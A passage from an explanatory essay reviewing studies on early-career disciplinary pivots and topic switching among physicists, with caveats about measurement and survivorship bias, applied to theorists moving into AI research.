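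*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller penalty for people who changed subject at the start of their careers. The study covered all 171,347 PhD applications to a large US public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject. The researchers measured the distance between subjects by comparing the text of published abstracts, and adjusted for grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and other factors. A move of average distance reduced the chance of admission from 15.0% to 14.2%, about as much as a drop of 0.06 in grade average on a four-point scale.

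Among those who enrolled, at any given time the average student who had changed subject graduated at a rate 10.7% lower than one who had stayed. Of these results, this comes closest to measuring learning speed, and it suggests that newcomers take somewhat longer to finish. But they published about as much as those who stayed, and their papers were cited about as often. They were also no more likely to be in the top 20% of their class for publications or citations, so changing subject didn't look like a gamble with a small chance of a big success.

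The admissions penalty was 74% smaller for applicants who had a recommendation letter from someone in the new field. The difference wasn't statistically significant on the team's main measure, though it was on two others. The smaller penalty fits what happened to the theorists, most of whom had a friend or coauthor in AI before they had any results there. The team's definition of distance between fields is a little odd for this purpose, since it counts moving from physics to astronomy as a large change and from electrical engineering to computer science as a small one. PhD students also differ from 30-year-old theorists, who have more training and more to unlearn.

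Two studies look at physicists specifically. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 people with at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked two papers by the same person if the papers shared a reference, treated each cluster of linked papers as a topic, and calculated how often a physicist's next paper was on a different topic from the last one. The most productive tenth switched less than average during their first 12 years and more than average after that. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage. Most of these differences are statistically significant, but the paper shows them as curves and gives no single effect size.

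The study measured how often people went back and forth between topics, so it may not be the warning to young theorists that it first appears to be. A theorist who leaves black holes for neural networks and never returns has switched only once, and by this measure may count as switching less than a colleague who alternates between two problems in the same subfield.

Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, studied something closer to a real move and found more encouraging results. They used the standard subject codes of physics journals to compare the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists. The more someone's subject had changed, the more likely their citations were to have risen, and the change made no clear difference to how fast they published. The correlation was strong (0.78), but it was between averages for groups of physicists with similar changes, so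 it exaggerates how well one could predict an individual's outcome. The sample included only physicists with at least 16 papers, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, it omits anyone who tried a new area and failed to publish enough. The table of theorists has the same survivorship bias.

Both studies cover only moves within physics. According to *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), earlier research had found that most physicists end their careers on entirely different topics from the ones they started with, but often within the same general area. Someone who moves from superconductors to magnets can keep the same department, journals and many colleagues. A theorist who joins an AI company usually keeps none of these and, like other researchers who go into industry, will probably publish less. A count of papers and citations would show almost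 nothing for Yao's year at Anthropic, even if his work on Claude was excellent.
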